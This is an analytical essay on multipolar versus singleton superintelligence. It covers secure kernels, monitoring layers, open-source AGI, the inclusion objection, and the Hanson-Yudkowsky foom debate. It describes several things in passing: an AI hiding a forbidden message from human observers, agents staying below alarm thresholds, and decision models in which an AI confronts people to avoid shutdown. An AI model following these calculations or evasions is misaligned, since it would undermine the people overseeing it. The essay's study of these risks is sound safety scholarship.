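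The standard example of a better design is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach). *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains that a program on seL4 needs a "capability", a kind of digital key, for every region of memory or other object it uses. An attacker who takes over one program gets only that program's keys, so the system can withstand attacks even if each program is easy to break. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4 isolates programs in this way. seL4 also protected autonomous systems from attackers in a test by DARPA, an American military research agency.

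The proof matters because it holds however clever the attacker is. If no sequence of instructions can get a program past its limits, a superintelligence can't find one. Peterson and colleagues conclude that people could, in principle, make software secure against a superintelligence before anyone builds one. Cryptography generally offers a weaker guarantee, because most of it relies on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a cleverer attacker might find a way to solve them.

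Even seL4's proof assumes that the chip behaves as its designers say, and a manufacturer could have built in a trap door. Peterson and colleagues suggest running an openly published processor design on reprogrammable chips. If each chip had its own random layout, nobody could plant a trap door that worked on most of them. But they estimate that this would make computing at least ten times more expensive, and an extra cost of 3% is enough to put most companies in the industry off a security measure.

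The proof also doesn't cover the people in charge, whom a superintelligence might persuade to let it out. Peterson and colleagues find it implausible that they would be so gullible, but this looks like a weak point, since ordinary fraudsters often fool careful people.

Most of the techniques needed for secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software without them. Peterson and colleagues therefore want to grow secure systems alongside the old ones until they can take over, as personal computers took over from mainframes. They don't expect a disaster to speed this up, because people in a panic turn to accepted methods, including ones that don't work.

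Peterson and colleagues find more hope in cryptocurrencies, where thieves attack weak systems from the start and only strong ones survive. But hackers exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network, and took about $60 million. Ethereum's community then changed the network's software to reverse the theft. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because it showed that people could override rules that were supposed to be treated as law.

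### Contracts, reputation and monitoring

Computer security limits what an agent can reach, but an agent can still do harm with the access it legitimately has. An AI accountant needs access to its client's books and could misuse them without breaking into anything. Peterson and colleagues therefore combine six methods that anyone who delegates a task can use: choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, limit its powers, explain the task clearly, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Each method can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, good rewards can make cheating unprofitable for the accountant, and monitoring can catch it if it cheats anyway.

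No contract can cover every situation, and the Foresight Institute chapter points out that people rely heavily on reputation and feeling to fill the gaps. Someone who cheats may find no more work, and most people feel ashamed and show it. AI systems may have no such feelings and may hide their intentions much better. The chapter describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had unfavorable inside information about Microsoft. Its instructions forbade it to reveal the information but let it talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers missed the hidden message, but a second AI worked it out and gave advice based on it.

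AI systems could be easier to trust than people in one respect, since they can let others read their code. According to the chapter, research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that programs that can check in advance how others will respond might cooperate where people would expect them not to. Alice's program could be written to hand over her work as soon as Bob's arrives, and Bob could verify this before sending anything. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* expresses the hope that AI assistants could make agreements so easy to find, negotiate and enforce that large groups could solve common problems without a central authority.

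The Foresight Institute chapter warns that the same ability might let AI systems cooperate with one another better than humans can. It also says that voluntary dealings might break down if one member became nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. All these methods therefore assume that no member outgrows the others and that enough members would resist misconduct.

### Building AI in the open

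Goertzel and Pitt (2012) reach similar conclusions from a different starting point in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They were building OpenCog, an open-source AI project, and thought it very unlikely that any method could guarantee the friendliness of a mind far beyond our own. They believed developers could at most improve the odds.

Goertzel and Pitt believed that open development probably improved the odds of a good outcome, though they admitted this was an intuition. More people look for faults in published code. A small group that works in secret may claim to know what is best for everyone, but rivals can seize its work, its leaders can change and its members can defect. One objection is that terrorists could copy open code and build something dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt replied that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists rarely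 use it, because few have the skill to turn it into working technology. This reply gets weaker as AI systems supply more of that skill.

Goertzel and Pitt also described how a network could come to reflect human values. They preferred to have people work out what they want through long discussions with those who disagree with them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would have a machine work out what humanity would want, but Goertzel and Pitt doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. One of their models was a method in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail, which helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. The aim is a blend of views, rather than an average, in which every side recognises the essentials of its own. This is a fairly concrete account of what it would mean to reflect human values, but nobody has tried the method on anything like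 the scale of humanity.

A community of AI systems with similar ethics and roughly equal power would then help keep its members to these values, because the others could correct one that went wrong. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that this would not protect against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest, and they wanted early self-improvement to happen slowly, with many people involved. They also considered an "AGI Nanny", an AI with the power to police the world and stop anyone from building more advanced systems until humanity was ready. The Nanny would nearly be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Goertzel and Pitt saw serious risks in it, but no reason in principle why it couldn't work.

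Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) renewed the case for openness in reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, with checks that everyone had done so. Goertzel answers that such checks can work only while advanced AI needs huge data centres that inspectors can find. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead and to develop defensive abilities faster than offensive ones. Goertzel expects everyone else to have the same abilities within months, and points out that anyone with a copy of a model can retrain it for attack.

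Goertzel's essay proposes a network in which AI systems run on many ordinary computers, share a constantly updated body of knowledge and build up reputations with one another. Goertzel does not claim that decentralised AI is automatically safe, since anyone can copy a published model and remove its safeguards. But someone who copied this network's code would not get its computers, shared knowledge or reputations, and would fall further behind as the network improved. People could also read the logical steps in the systems' reasoning, and a constitution would limit what the members could decide together.

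The safety of such a network would depend on seven conditions, which Goertzel calls "hinges". They include whether advanced AI can run on ordinary hardware, whether a large network improves faster than a breakaway group, and whether early advantages help attackers more than defenders. Goertzel acknowledges the main weaknesses. An AI a tenth as capable as the network might still be able to design a deadly pathogen, and no response could undo its release. A government might rebuild the network's advantages for itself. Nobody has shown how to stop the richest participants from capturing the network's governance.

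In the essay, Goertzel also argues for his own projects, Hyperon and ASI Chain, and he does not measure how much a breakaway copy would lose. The strongest AI systems of 2026 still come from companies with enormous data centres, so the first of the seven conditions does not yet hold for the most advanced AI.

### General intelligence from many specialised agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, researchers at Google DeepMind develop the idea of a network into a research proposal. Their main hypothesis, "patchwork AGI", is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. For example, four agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A might have B find news and company filings, C extract figures from them and D write code to analyse the figures. A would then combine the results.

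Agents already have standard ways to find and communicate with one another, and the paper suggests these may matter as much as improvements in the agents. General intelligence could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for sharing out tasks. People might not notice at first, because developers mostly test one system at a time. The paper recommends watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve, and for "intelligence cores", its term for stable clusters of agents that work closely together.

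Some of the evidence for this hypothesis has already weakened. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, described single models as patchy, with most able to handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. A year later, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models improve, specialists become less necessary for filling gaps in their abilities, although cheaper specialists might still get most of the work.

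The four layers of safeguards in *Distributional AGI Safety* could be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong, because they would apply to any economy of AI agents.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples | Weak point that the paper acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules for dealings between agents | Verified owners, deposits, automatic halts | Every link to the outside world is a possible escape route |
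| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Alignment training, resistance to malicious instructions, an off switch | Methods for reading an agent's reasoning are still unreliable |
| Monitoring | Catch failures that nobody foresaw | Independent inspectors, simulated attacks, searches for intelligence cores | Agents may learn to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm |
| Regulation | Hold people and companies responsible | Liability, insurance, limits on any one group's power | Powerful people or AI systems might capture the central institutions |

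The market rules are the most detailed part. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, so that someone is always accountable for what it does. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would put down a deposit, which could go to the injured party if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent. Agents would also pay for the costs they impose on others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for trying to add text that was 95% redundant to a shared database, because such text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone.

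The principle of least authority applies here as well. An agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call one that has access to data. If trading suddenly sped up, or one group took over much of the computing power, automatic circuit breakers would slow down a few agents or, in an emergency, pause nearly all of them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* argues that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible dealings between agents more easily than the hidden workings of one mind. It also says that each agent must still be individually aligned. Safer agents might cost more and lose business to careless ones, so they would have to earn higher prices. Agents might also collude without communicating. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market.

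Four layers give much more protection than one only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer would miss a dangerous event one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. If the same trick worked against all four, such as an agent hiding what it can do, they could all miss it nearly one time in ten. The paper reports no tests of the whole system and describes many of the measures as not yet fully developed.

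### Whether many minds would outperform one

A network could be safer than a single system and still lose to it, if the single system were better at research. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* argues that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI systems. The argument relies partly on a theorem by Hong and Page, which shows that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. We can picture problem-solvers as climbers looking for the highest peak in thick fog. The best climbers tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck on the same lower peaks. In a varied group, someone can often continue from where another stopped.

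The paper also uses the history of science to argue that a community can be bold and careful at the same time, because different people can take each approach. This is hard for any single mind to do. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcers, and research on the idea almost disappeared. A few dissenters kept working on it, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for it. Similarly, the Wright brothers could pursue a long shot because other researchers were following more cautious lines.

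For AI, this means building systems that think differently from one another. A model has the same blind spots when it criticises its work as when it produced it. Many current models contain separate "experts", but developers train these experts together towards one objective, so they share blind spots too. Making some copies' answers more random helps, as does telling one copy to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* predicts that models with different training data and different designs will have the least similar errors. These models could work in small teams, under a manager, or in separate groups that publish their results and check each other's, as scientists do.

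Variety also makes the network more resilient. According to the paper, nearly every major economic model failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis because economists shared the same assumptions. A thousand AI agents built on one model could all fail in the same way at once.

The paper argues from theory and history and reports no new experiments. The theorem assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer, and that wherever one gets stuck, another can make progress. A superintelligence that always found the best answer alone would gain nothing from working with others. Even if varied groups do outperform single systems, one company or AI could run such a group, which would still count as one party and could become a singleton.

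## The objection that any network must include the first superintelligence

Critics of the network view answer that any broad network would have to include the first superintelligence. If that system could overpower everyone else, the network would survive only as long as the system let it.

This argument doesn't seem to have a standard published statement. The closest thing to a direct exchange is *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), which responds both to the Foresight Institute's hopes for checks and balances among AI systems and to Yudkowsky's claim that having many equally powerful AIs would not save humanity. One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that the AIs might cooperate so well that people would face, in effect, one unchecked government. But that is a danger from equals, and the inclusion objection is about a system that has no equals yet. A reconstruction of it runs:

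1. Some system will be the first superintelligence.
2. For a time, it will be able to stop every other system from catching up.
3. During that time, a broad network can exist only if the first system permits it.
4. What it permits depends on its goals.
5. Its goals must therefore be good before the question of a network can arise.

Each step appears in the literature. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason that a first AI that knows it is first would want to attack all potential rivals as soon as it could. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a strategy of improving so fast that even rivals only slightly behind can't recover, which relies on the second premise. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) sets out, and then questions, the argument that a superintelligence with a large enough lead would use it to form a singleton. Millidge's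 essay also concludes that everything would then depend on whether this one AI was aligned.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. They show only that the first system must tolerate a network, which it might do without being good.

In using the word "before", the objection also assumes the first system's power, which supporters of a network hope to prevent. If they can, work on the network has to come first. The objection is therefore strongest against people who want a network but have no plan for a period when one system might be far ahead.

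### Could the first system stop the rest?

The first premise is hard to deny, since some system has to cross any threshold first. But being first doesn't necessarily give that system special power. If AI improves gradually, the first system to far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work may arrive when armies, banks and rival laboratories already use many systems that are almost as good.

Bostrom's takeover scenario, as *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, requires much more than an AI being first. The AI improves itself recursively, plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts openly. Its relevant abilities substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, which would include all the systems that were almost as good.

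According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes ten days, and the rival is four days behind and needs three days to prepare a defence. The defence is ready on day seven, so the attack fails. On this model, being first does not guarantee success, though how large a lead to expect is a factual question.

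The existence of near-equals does not fully answer the objection, however, because critics can restate it about the first system able to overrule everyone else, whether that is the first superintelligence or the hundredth. A network would have to keep every later member from reaching that position. It would at least have had time to learn from many weaker systems and discard bad designs, although the step to a system that nobody could stop would still be untested.

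### Would it want to?

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* points out that an AI can have goals without wanting power over the whole world. Even an AI that wants such power might not think the attempt is worth the risk.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a choice between attacking and leaving rivals alone. Let *w* be the value to the AI of winning, *f* the value of attacking and failing, and *n* the value of not attacking. If it has a probability *q* of winning, it does better by attacking when

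*q* × *w* + (1 − *q*) × *f* > *n*.

If failing is no worse than never having tried, any chance of victory is reason enough for the AI to attack. If failing is worse than not trying, the number of rivals matters a lot. For example, if winning is worth 100, peace 60 and failure nothing, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of winning. It would attack a single rival that it could beat 95% of the time, but not ten such rivals if it had to beat them all, because its chance of doing so would be just under 60%. This assumes that the ten attacks succeed or fail independently, which they would not if the rivals shared the same flaws.

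An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has less reason to attack and more reason to defend itself. The same is true of an AI whose goals have a limit, because it would gain less from ruling the world.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect the first system to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They doubt that bargaining would prevent an attack, because each side would have reason to lie about its strength and any concession by the weaker side would make a later attack easier. They present a substantial penalty for failure and uncertainty about who leads mainly as conditions people could try to create.

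If people succeeded, the third premise would be false. A system that leaves others alone because attacking them is too dangerous isn't granting them permission it could withdraw at will. Even if its goals were quite bad, it would leave them alone as long as the danger lasted.

### If the first superintelligence is a collective

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) questions whether there could be a single first agent. It argues that a stable singleton would have to be fully unified, but that everything we know about minds and political communities suggests they always contain divisions.

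This is a reasonable warning against picturing a superintelligence as one person with one will. But much of the evidence comes from human beings and their institutions, and *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that an AI, unlike people, could have parts that all share the goals of the whole at all times. Internal divisions also do little to protect outsiders, since many empires with bitter factions at court have still conquered their neighbours.

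A large group of AI systems from one developer is a harder case. Each system might be less than superintelligent on its own, but together they might coordinate far better than any human organisation. If none of them could refuse to act with the rest, the group counts as one party, and the inclusion objection applies to it as it would to a single machine.

If the members really are independent, the first superintelligence is already a network. Something like this would happen if general intelligence first emerged among many specialised agents with different owners, as the researchers at Google DeepMind suggested. The first task would then be to get the group's rules right, since there would be no single set of goals to make friendly. This could be just as urgent, because the group might become too powerful for outsiders to reform.

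### Law without shared values

Others might also be able to hold the first system in check even if it wasn't friendly. Hanson argues for this possibility in *Prefer Law To Values* by comparing it to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree would want low prices and neighbours who respected their property, and would care much less about how those neighbours answered a survey on values. Similarly, Hanson argues, if robots far more capable than people settle disputes with them under the same law that keeps the peace among the robots, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they no longer run.

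The philosopher David Chalmers was more worried about values. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, by Hanson, quotes him as saying that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. Hanson replies that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace among people with very different values. These arrangements depend on commitments and the ability to monitor important actions, and very little on sympathy. Hanson wants people and robots to live mixed together under common institutions, so that many alliances of interest would include both.

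In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compares this with Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that we can prove will always have benign values and pass them on to every system they create. Hanson thinks it looks "far easier" to enforce contracts in which an older generation pays a younger one to keep certain loyalties, which has many historical precedents.

Hanson is probably right that peace requires much less agreement than people think. But one reader of *Prefer Law To Values* objected that the law would also have to include effective ways to prevent centralised power. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument as a reply to the inclusion objection, because law restrains only those whom someone else can punish, and the second premise describes a system that nobody can punish. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to prevent such a system from arising, but law would offer little protection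 if one did.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson differently, arguing that an AI that actually wanted us to have what we want would be far better than one that merely traded with us. It compares what someone gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if everyone in it wanted above all to please them. That may be true, but it shows how good success would be rather than how much success humanity needs.

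### How friendly does it have to be?

The objection could support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that the first superintelligence must be fully friendly, so that humanity would do well even if it ruled. The weak conclusion is that it must be willing or obliged to let others survive with enough power to look after themselves. Only the weak conclusion follows from the first four premises.

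*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree now to bind whichever of them reaches superintelligence first to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, since the first fifth is worth far more to them than the last. But the paper points out that once one side has won, it no longer has any incentive to share.

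Something must then hold the winner to its promise. If other powers can still punish it for breaking the promise, no system has the power that the second premise describes. If nobody can, the obligation works only if the winning system, or the people who command it, are willing to keep the promise.

Making a system willing to coexist with others should be easier in one respect, because its designers don't need a full account of what is good. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that developers don't need to build AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue extremely hard. Slightly wrong goals are a real danger in an AI that pursues them that hard, but people can aim to build a different kind, especially while AI is at intermediate levels of ability.

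Unfriendly wants may also take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score. Its developers could give it the score, as long as they hadn't caught it behaving dangerously and doing so didn't make it less useful or more ambitious. An AI that can get what it wants from its developers has less to gain from conquest, though it might still want to make sure that nobody ever stopped providing it.

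In another respect, the weak aim may be no easier. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can yet choose an AI's goals, developers can't make an AI leave others standing any more than they can make it good. How much easier the weak aim is depends on whether the main difficulty is choosing the right goals or getting a machine to have them, and nobody has measured this.

The weak aim also needs careful wording. In an early online discussion, one participant imagined an AI that wanted the universe to contain as many distinct intelligences as possible and would therefore create other AIs instead of suppressing them. Another replied that such an AI might better achieve this goal by destroying every rival and filling the universe with slightly different minds of low intelligence.

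The others that keep power also have to include people. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), defines the danger as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many. The first superintelligence could allow a large and varied network of AIs in which people had no part. The weak conclusion would then hold, but the network would not reflect human values.

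### Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes something close to a willing first system in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but thinks people could reduce the risk by designing it to be humble, cautious and multilateral.

A humble AI would take seriously the chance that it was wrong, even when talking to people who knew much less. Schwitzgebel compares such an AI to a professor who could win any argument with a student about Kant but still allows that the student might be right on some point. Imagining another superintelligence that disagreed with it could help the AI stay humble.

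A cautious AI would often hold back from doing what it thought best if that would be disruptive. It would take a small step, then wait to see how others reacted. Schwitzgebel thinks standard theories of rational choice have a problem because they make everyone "a decider for the world." Suppose 99% of people think one outcome is better, but any one person can bring about the other. A single dissenter who acts on their own judgement then decides for everybody.

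A multilateral AI would seek the approval of others, including people and AI systems with different designs and goals, before acting, and it would not manipulate them into agreeing. Schwitzgebel adds that even a superintelligence often couldn't predict what another one would do, because the only way to do so might be to run the other system's entire reasoning. This gives each a practical reason to be cautious.

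Schwitzgebel's AI would not need a complete theory of what is good, because it would keep asking others. But, as in a network built on consent, somebody would still have to decide whose approval counts. Schwitzgebel also offers Daoism as a model, in which the AI values people as a nature lover values wild animals and mostly leaves them alone. One reader warned that this attitude could lead the AI to preserve humanity like a landscape or manage people without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The reader later added that the attitude would give the AI almost unlimited licence to experiment on us.

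Competition is another difficulty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that competitors that do not put gaining power first will lose influence to those that do. If a humble AI waits for approval while a less scrupulous rival catches up, its humility may not protect anyone for long. It might have to stop the rival, and if no other system could, it would be acting much like a singleton, at least on security.

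### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by seizing control from people. In the model, the AI receives a reward *r* at each time step while it is running. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's present value to the AI by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient AI.

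If the AI cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step, and after that it receives nothing. If it confronts them, it pays a one-off cost *C*, goes without that step's reward and then runs forever in complete safety. The two options are worth

- cooperation: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- confrontation: −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ).

Setting *r* to 1, so that costs are in steps' worth of reward, confrontation pays whenever *C* is below

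γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The table gives three of Saklakov's examples, plus two cases that apply the same formula to shutdown risks of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

| Patience (γ) | Chance of shutdown at each step (*p*) | Confrontation pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 48.75 steps' reward |
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.0 steps' reward |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | Never pays, even if free |
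| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 3.74 steps' reward |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | Never pays, even if free |

A more patient AI will sacrifice more to escape the same risk. For any risk above zero, a sufficiently patient AI will confront people, however much it must sacrifice. If the risk is exactly zero, confrontation is never worthwhile, because the AI would lose one step's reward and gain nothing.

That last result shows that the model leaves out the motive to gain resources. Its AI earns the same reward after a takeover as before, so its only motive for taking over is to avoid being switched off. Bostrom's paperclip machine would also want the world's resources, and a promise never to switch it off would not remove that motive.

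Saklakov then lets people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down preemptively, with both sides knowing each other's incentives. A stable peace is possible only if the AI would lose by confronting people. If it would gain or break even, they expect betrayal and shut it down. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one with an enormous *C*, so the result that it never confronts anyone follows almost directly from the definition.

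However, even a hostile AI would meet the condition for peace if confrontation had large enough practical downsides for it. So in this model, peace requires only the weak conclusion.

The model's most important limit is its assumption that a takeover always succeeds, since a network would protect people largely by making failure likely. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, an AI with a γ of 0.99 and a one-in-100 risk of shutdown at each step would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other cost. The model also keeps the cost fixed, so the AI has no reason to wait until it is stronger, as many people fear it would.

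Saklakov's analysis also covers only one AI and one human authority. For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that one with nothing to lose by confrontation could draw all the others into conflict. If that is right, friendliness matters for every powerful member of a network, not only for the first. Saklakov also warns that checking an AI's incentives may take too much computation to be practical, so people might not know whether the condition for peace held.

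### Should anyone try to build the first system?

Accepting the inclusion objection doesn't commit anyone to building a friendly singleton themselves. People argued about this on early online forums on AI risk. One participant thought that any AI that let others arise would have to keep fighting to survive and would eventually lose, so a singleton was the obvious stable outcome. Another replied that a friendly project would just be one more dangerous project, because it would deliberately build the same features that made the others dangerous, such as general ability and unlimited self-improvement. This participant preferred limited tools, and teams of people and software, that could help other projects avoid disaster.

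The reply was that the danger from other projects exists anyway. Suppose a superintelligence that nobody has made friendly is almost certain to be fatal. Trying to build a friendly one then helps if the attempt is less likely to end in disaster than someone else is to build an unfriendly one without it. For example, an attempt with a 60% chance of disaster is worth making if the chance that someone else would otherwise build an unfriendly one is 90%, but it makes things worse if that chance is only 30%.

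This comparison assumes that the friendly project would finish before the others and would not make them hurry. It also treats the second probability as fixed, although an agreement to halt development might lower it. Someone could therefore accept every premise of the inclusion objection and still think nobody should build the first system yet.

Other participants found the plan bizarre. They argued that humanity had improved most people's lives by limiting the power of rulers, yet clever people now wanted to build a dictator and prove that it would be kind. They preferred to enhance human minds, keeping people roughly equal and preserving democracy. One reply was that the software in an enhanced mind would eventually far outweigh the human brain, so enhancement would only delay the choice between one ruler and many.

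### What would a friendly first system build?

Even if the first system turns out to be friendly, it must still decide what to do with its power. It could keep all of it, share it with other AI systems, or hand most of it to human governments and keep only enough to prevent wars. Wanting what is good for humanity does not settle this choice, since people who want that also disagree about it.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called the choice between one and many superintelligent systems "a real dilemma". Interactions among many systems would be so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help people. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and its owners would be tempted to abuse it. Hibbard also considered a middle option in which many systems negotiate a common set of goals, much as people do in politics and trade.

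If the first system uses its own judgement, its builders have to make that judgement good enough to choose a political order. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2001. If the system follows instructions, the people giving them have to choose. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam describes the hopeful version of a singleton as one designed by the most trustworthy people, "who also happened to get there first." There is no particular reason to expect the most trustworthy people to be first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states seeking international influence are more likely to be behind the most powerful systems, and warns that their competition may create a risk of catastrophe even if the systems are aligned.

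*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* starts from a similar situation, in which several governments each control an obedient superintelligence. Its author thinks humanity could survive with a handful of them, but not indefinitely unless the systems devise forms of coordination that nobody has thought of yet. Even if every superintelligence is obedient, then, most of the question about a network remains open.

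The two questions therefore can't be taken strictly in order. A first system meant to become a benevolent manager needs different goals from one meant to set up a constitution and step back. To choose between these goals, developers need some idea of which network would be safe and who should have a say in it. Research on networks would then be part of the work on the first system's goals, but it would make a difference only if those goals led the system to use that research.

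A friendly system that wanted to create a broad network would also have to decide whether to keep the ability to overrule everyone. If it did, it would still be the single ruler, however rarely it intervened, but without that ability it could no longer repair a network that went wrong.

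## Can the first system get far enough ahead?

The inclusion objection assumes that the first superintelligence could, for a time, stop every other system from catching up. Whether it could is mostly a question of fact, and the rest of the dispute depends most on the answer. A system a few months ahead of its nearest rival might be unstoppable or only slightly better at the same jobs, depending on how fast AI is improving at that point and how long a takeover would take.

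### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a sudden, enormous rise in one AI's abilities, which they called "foom", while Hanson expected growth to spread over many firms.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that kept its tools to itself, used them to improve one another and stayed out of sight until it could dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding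 in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed what decides how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads tend to be large when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when one win makes the next easier. Many competitors, information leaks and shared standards tend to keep leads small. The form of life that survives on Earth seems to have eliminated every other, but farming and industry had much less one-sided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaks.

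Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide, because human brains had stayed much the same while human knowledge grew. An AI that rewrote itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He expected this loop either to stall or to accelerate sharply, since steady growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He also expected the gains to stay with the system that made them, because AI projects in 2008 used so many incompatible designs that a system could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to another system.

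They also disagreed about what "fast" meant. Hanson estimated that an AI going from insignificance to world takeover in about a week would have to double its abilities some sixty times. Yudkowsky replied that programmers would first spend years bringing the AI to a critical point, and that from there it would need to become a hundred to a million times more capable to develop advanced nanotechnology. He added that the argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of." A slow rise could therefore still produce a single winner, but only if outsiders didn't find out or couldn't respond.

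Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) described two extremes. In the first, a few projects keep their results secret, and a seven-day lead grows into a large technological gap. In the second, many projects trade improvements and the laggards catch up because copying is easier than inventing, which is also why China's economy was growing faster than Australia's. Yudkowsky still leaned towards the first extreme, mainly because he expected very high returns to self-improvement. But Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had persuaded him that the second was "not completely unthinkable."

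### How their predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate, scores the predictions both men made along the way and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right, though, to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising. He also expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, while Hanson thought the copies were slightly more likely to come first.

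Hanson's view of computing power has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, so that improvements to one system would help others. Most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text.

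The review also agreed with Hanson that AI systems would easily share what they learn, but readers disputed this. One replied that a language model can train on another model's output but can't use its internal representations. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. Both seem right about what the systems can exchange, but the size of a lead depends more on whether developers can copy one another's methods.

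The importance of computing power counts both against and in favour of a large lead. An AI that needs a huge data centre can't take off unnoticed in a basement. But few companies can afford one, and Hanson himself lists having fewer competitors as a cause of larger leads.

None of this tests the main claim. In 2008 Yudkowsky said it would count against him to some degree if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI improving itself, and that is roughly what happened. He also ruled out the same smooth rise continuing well past human level without an intelligence explosion. That second prediction is only now being seriously tested, because AI systems now surpass experts in parts of mathematics and do a growing share of AI research.

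### The conditions for a decisive lead

In January 2026 Millidge set out what an AI would need to turn being first into a decisive strategic advantage. It would need a large enough lead, and enough time to turn its abilities into power before its rivals went through the same process. Each round of self-improvement would have to make the next at least about as productive, and the rounds would have to be short. Roughly, the AI's abilities would have to double in a time much shorter than its lead.

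Millidge doubts that these conditions will hold. Older arguments assumed that an AI would think roughly as fast as a processor runs, at billions of steps per second, so a round of improvement might take seconds or hours. Today's models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments per second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A company three months ahead would therefore complete at most one round before its rivals reached the same point. Returns also seem to diminish, since each further gain in performance requires a much larger increase in resources.

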